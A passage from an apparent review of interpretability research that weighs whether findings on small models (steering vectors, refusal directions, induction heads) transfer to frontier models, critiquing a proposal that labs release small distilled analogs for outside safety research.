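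These experiments start with models far larger than toy models, so they give no evidence that findings transfer from a digit classifier to a language model. The procedure cannot be applied to that pair, because both models must process the same prompts. The experiments also cover only directions and a probe, not circuits or sparse autoencoder features. Two models could represent refusal along corresponding directions but differ in how they compute when to refuse.

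### Small counterparts of frontier models

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments require any laboratory releasing a frontier model to also release a small "analog" with 0.5 to 5 per cent as many weights, trained on the same data and distilled from the large model. Outside researchers could then develop safety methods on the small model, and the laboratory could transfer them to the large one.

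The proposal argues that this should work because models' internal representations become more alike as they grow, and because capabilities improve smoothly with size. It also cites experiments that moved steering vectors between models. Oozeer, who co-wrote the proposal, and colleagues moved them from a model with 0.5 billion weights to models with 1.5 and 3 billion. Andrew Lee, Weber and colleagues moved them from models with 1 or 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion. The target was at most eight times as large as the source, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times as large as its analog. Armstrong and colleagues' later results cover part of that range, but only for directions.

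A finding may not transfer between models even when their representations converge. Armstrong and colleagues' models averaged 0.84 on a standard similarity index, where 1 means that two sets of activations have the same geometry. Yet a map fitted on ordinary questions transferred only about half of the refusal effect. A laboratory could add relevant prompts, but it would have to know which behaviour it was looking for. The proposal also cites Bricken and colleagues for a nearly one-to-one match between the features of models with 70 million and 1 billion weights, but their study used one-layer transformers.

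Smooth scaling is an even weaker argument, because a smooth curve can be used to predict how well a model will perform but not the mechanism it will use. Venkatesh found an abrupt change in mechanism within one family of models, and the smaller Chinchilla models couldn't do the multiple-choice task at all. Steerling-8B's forecasts were mostly accurate but missed problems that appeared late in its training. Distilling the analog from the frontier model wouldn't ensure that the two work the same way internally, since Lee, Foote and colleagues found in bilingual experiments that models with nearly identical outputs can differ internally. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours unique to frontier models might not appear in the analog, and call for continued testing.

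The cost estimate also looks low. The proposal puts an analog with 8 billion weights at $92,759, including 5,700 GPU-hours to train it from scratch. At an H100's peak speed, that is about 2 × 10²² FLOP. By the 6ND formula, this is enough to train a dense model of that size on about 420 billion tokens, roughly a third of Steerling-8B's training text. Training on all of a frontier model's data would probably cost many times more, though still a small fraction of the frontier model's own cost.

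The proposal is worth considering because it would give outside researchers more realistic models to study. It wouldn't justify treating a clean result on the analog as evidence that the frontier model is safe.

### Methods, mechanisms and principles

When researchers say that a result from a small model transfers to larger ones, they may mean that the method still works, that the same specific mechanism recurs, or that a general principle holds.

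| What may transfer | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| A method | Circuit-finding techniques worked on Chinchilla | Influence functions became less accurate in deeper networks |
| A specific mechanism | Induction heads appear in models from two layers to 13 billion weights | Smaller Chinchilla models could not match answers to letters |
| A general principle | Subliminal learning occurs in digit classifiers and language models | In language models it depended on conditions that digits had not revealed |

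Methods have the best support across model sizes, partly because a method can transfer even if the smaller and larger models work differently. Researchers only need to be able to run it on the larger model and confirm its output there, as Lieberum and colleagues did by swapping activations. Confirming the output is necessary because a method can run on a large model without producing useful results. Readability scores for sparse autoencoders, for example, could still be computed on large models but no longer distinguished trained networks from random ones.

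A specific mechanism found in a small model needs new evidence in each larger one. The evidence is strongest for induction heads, with removal experiments in models of up to 3 billion weights and correlational evidence in models of up to 13 billion. The name circuit was also found in models of up to 2.8 billion weights, but only within a single family. Both results provide little evidence about the many behaviours that small models lack.

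General principles are the hardest to confirm because they cover models that nobody has tested, and a vague principle can fit almost any result. The claim that networks store features in superposition is hard to refute unless it specifies how many features, in which layers and with how much overlap. Armstrong and colleagues' coverage condition is more useful because it predicts when a transfer will fail. Across more than 16,000 runs, the correlation between coverage and transfer success ranged from 0.45 to 0.71, depending on which finding they transferred.
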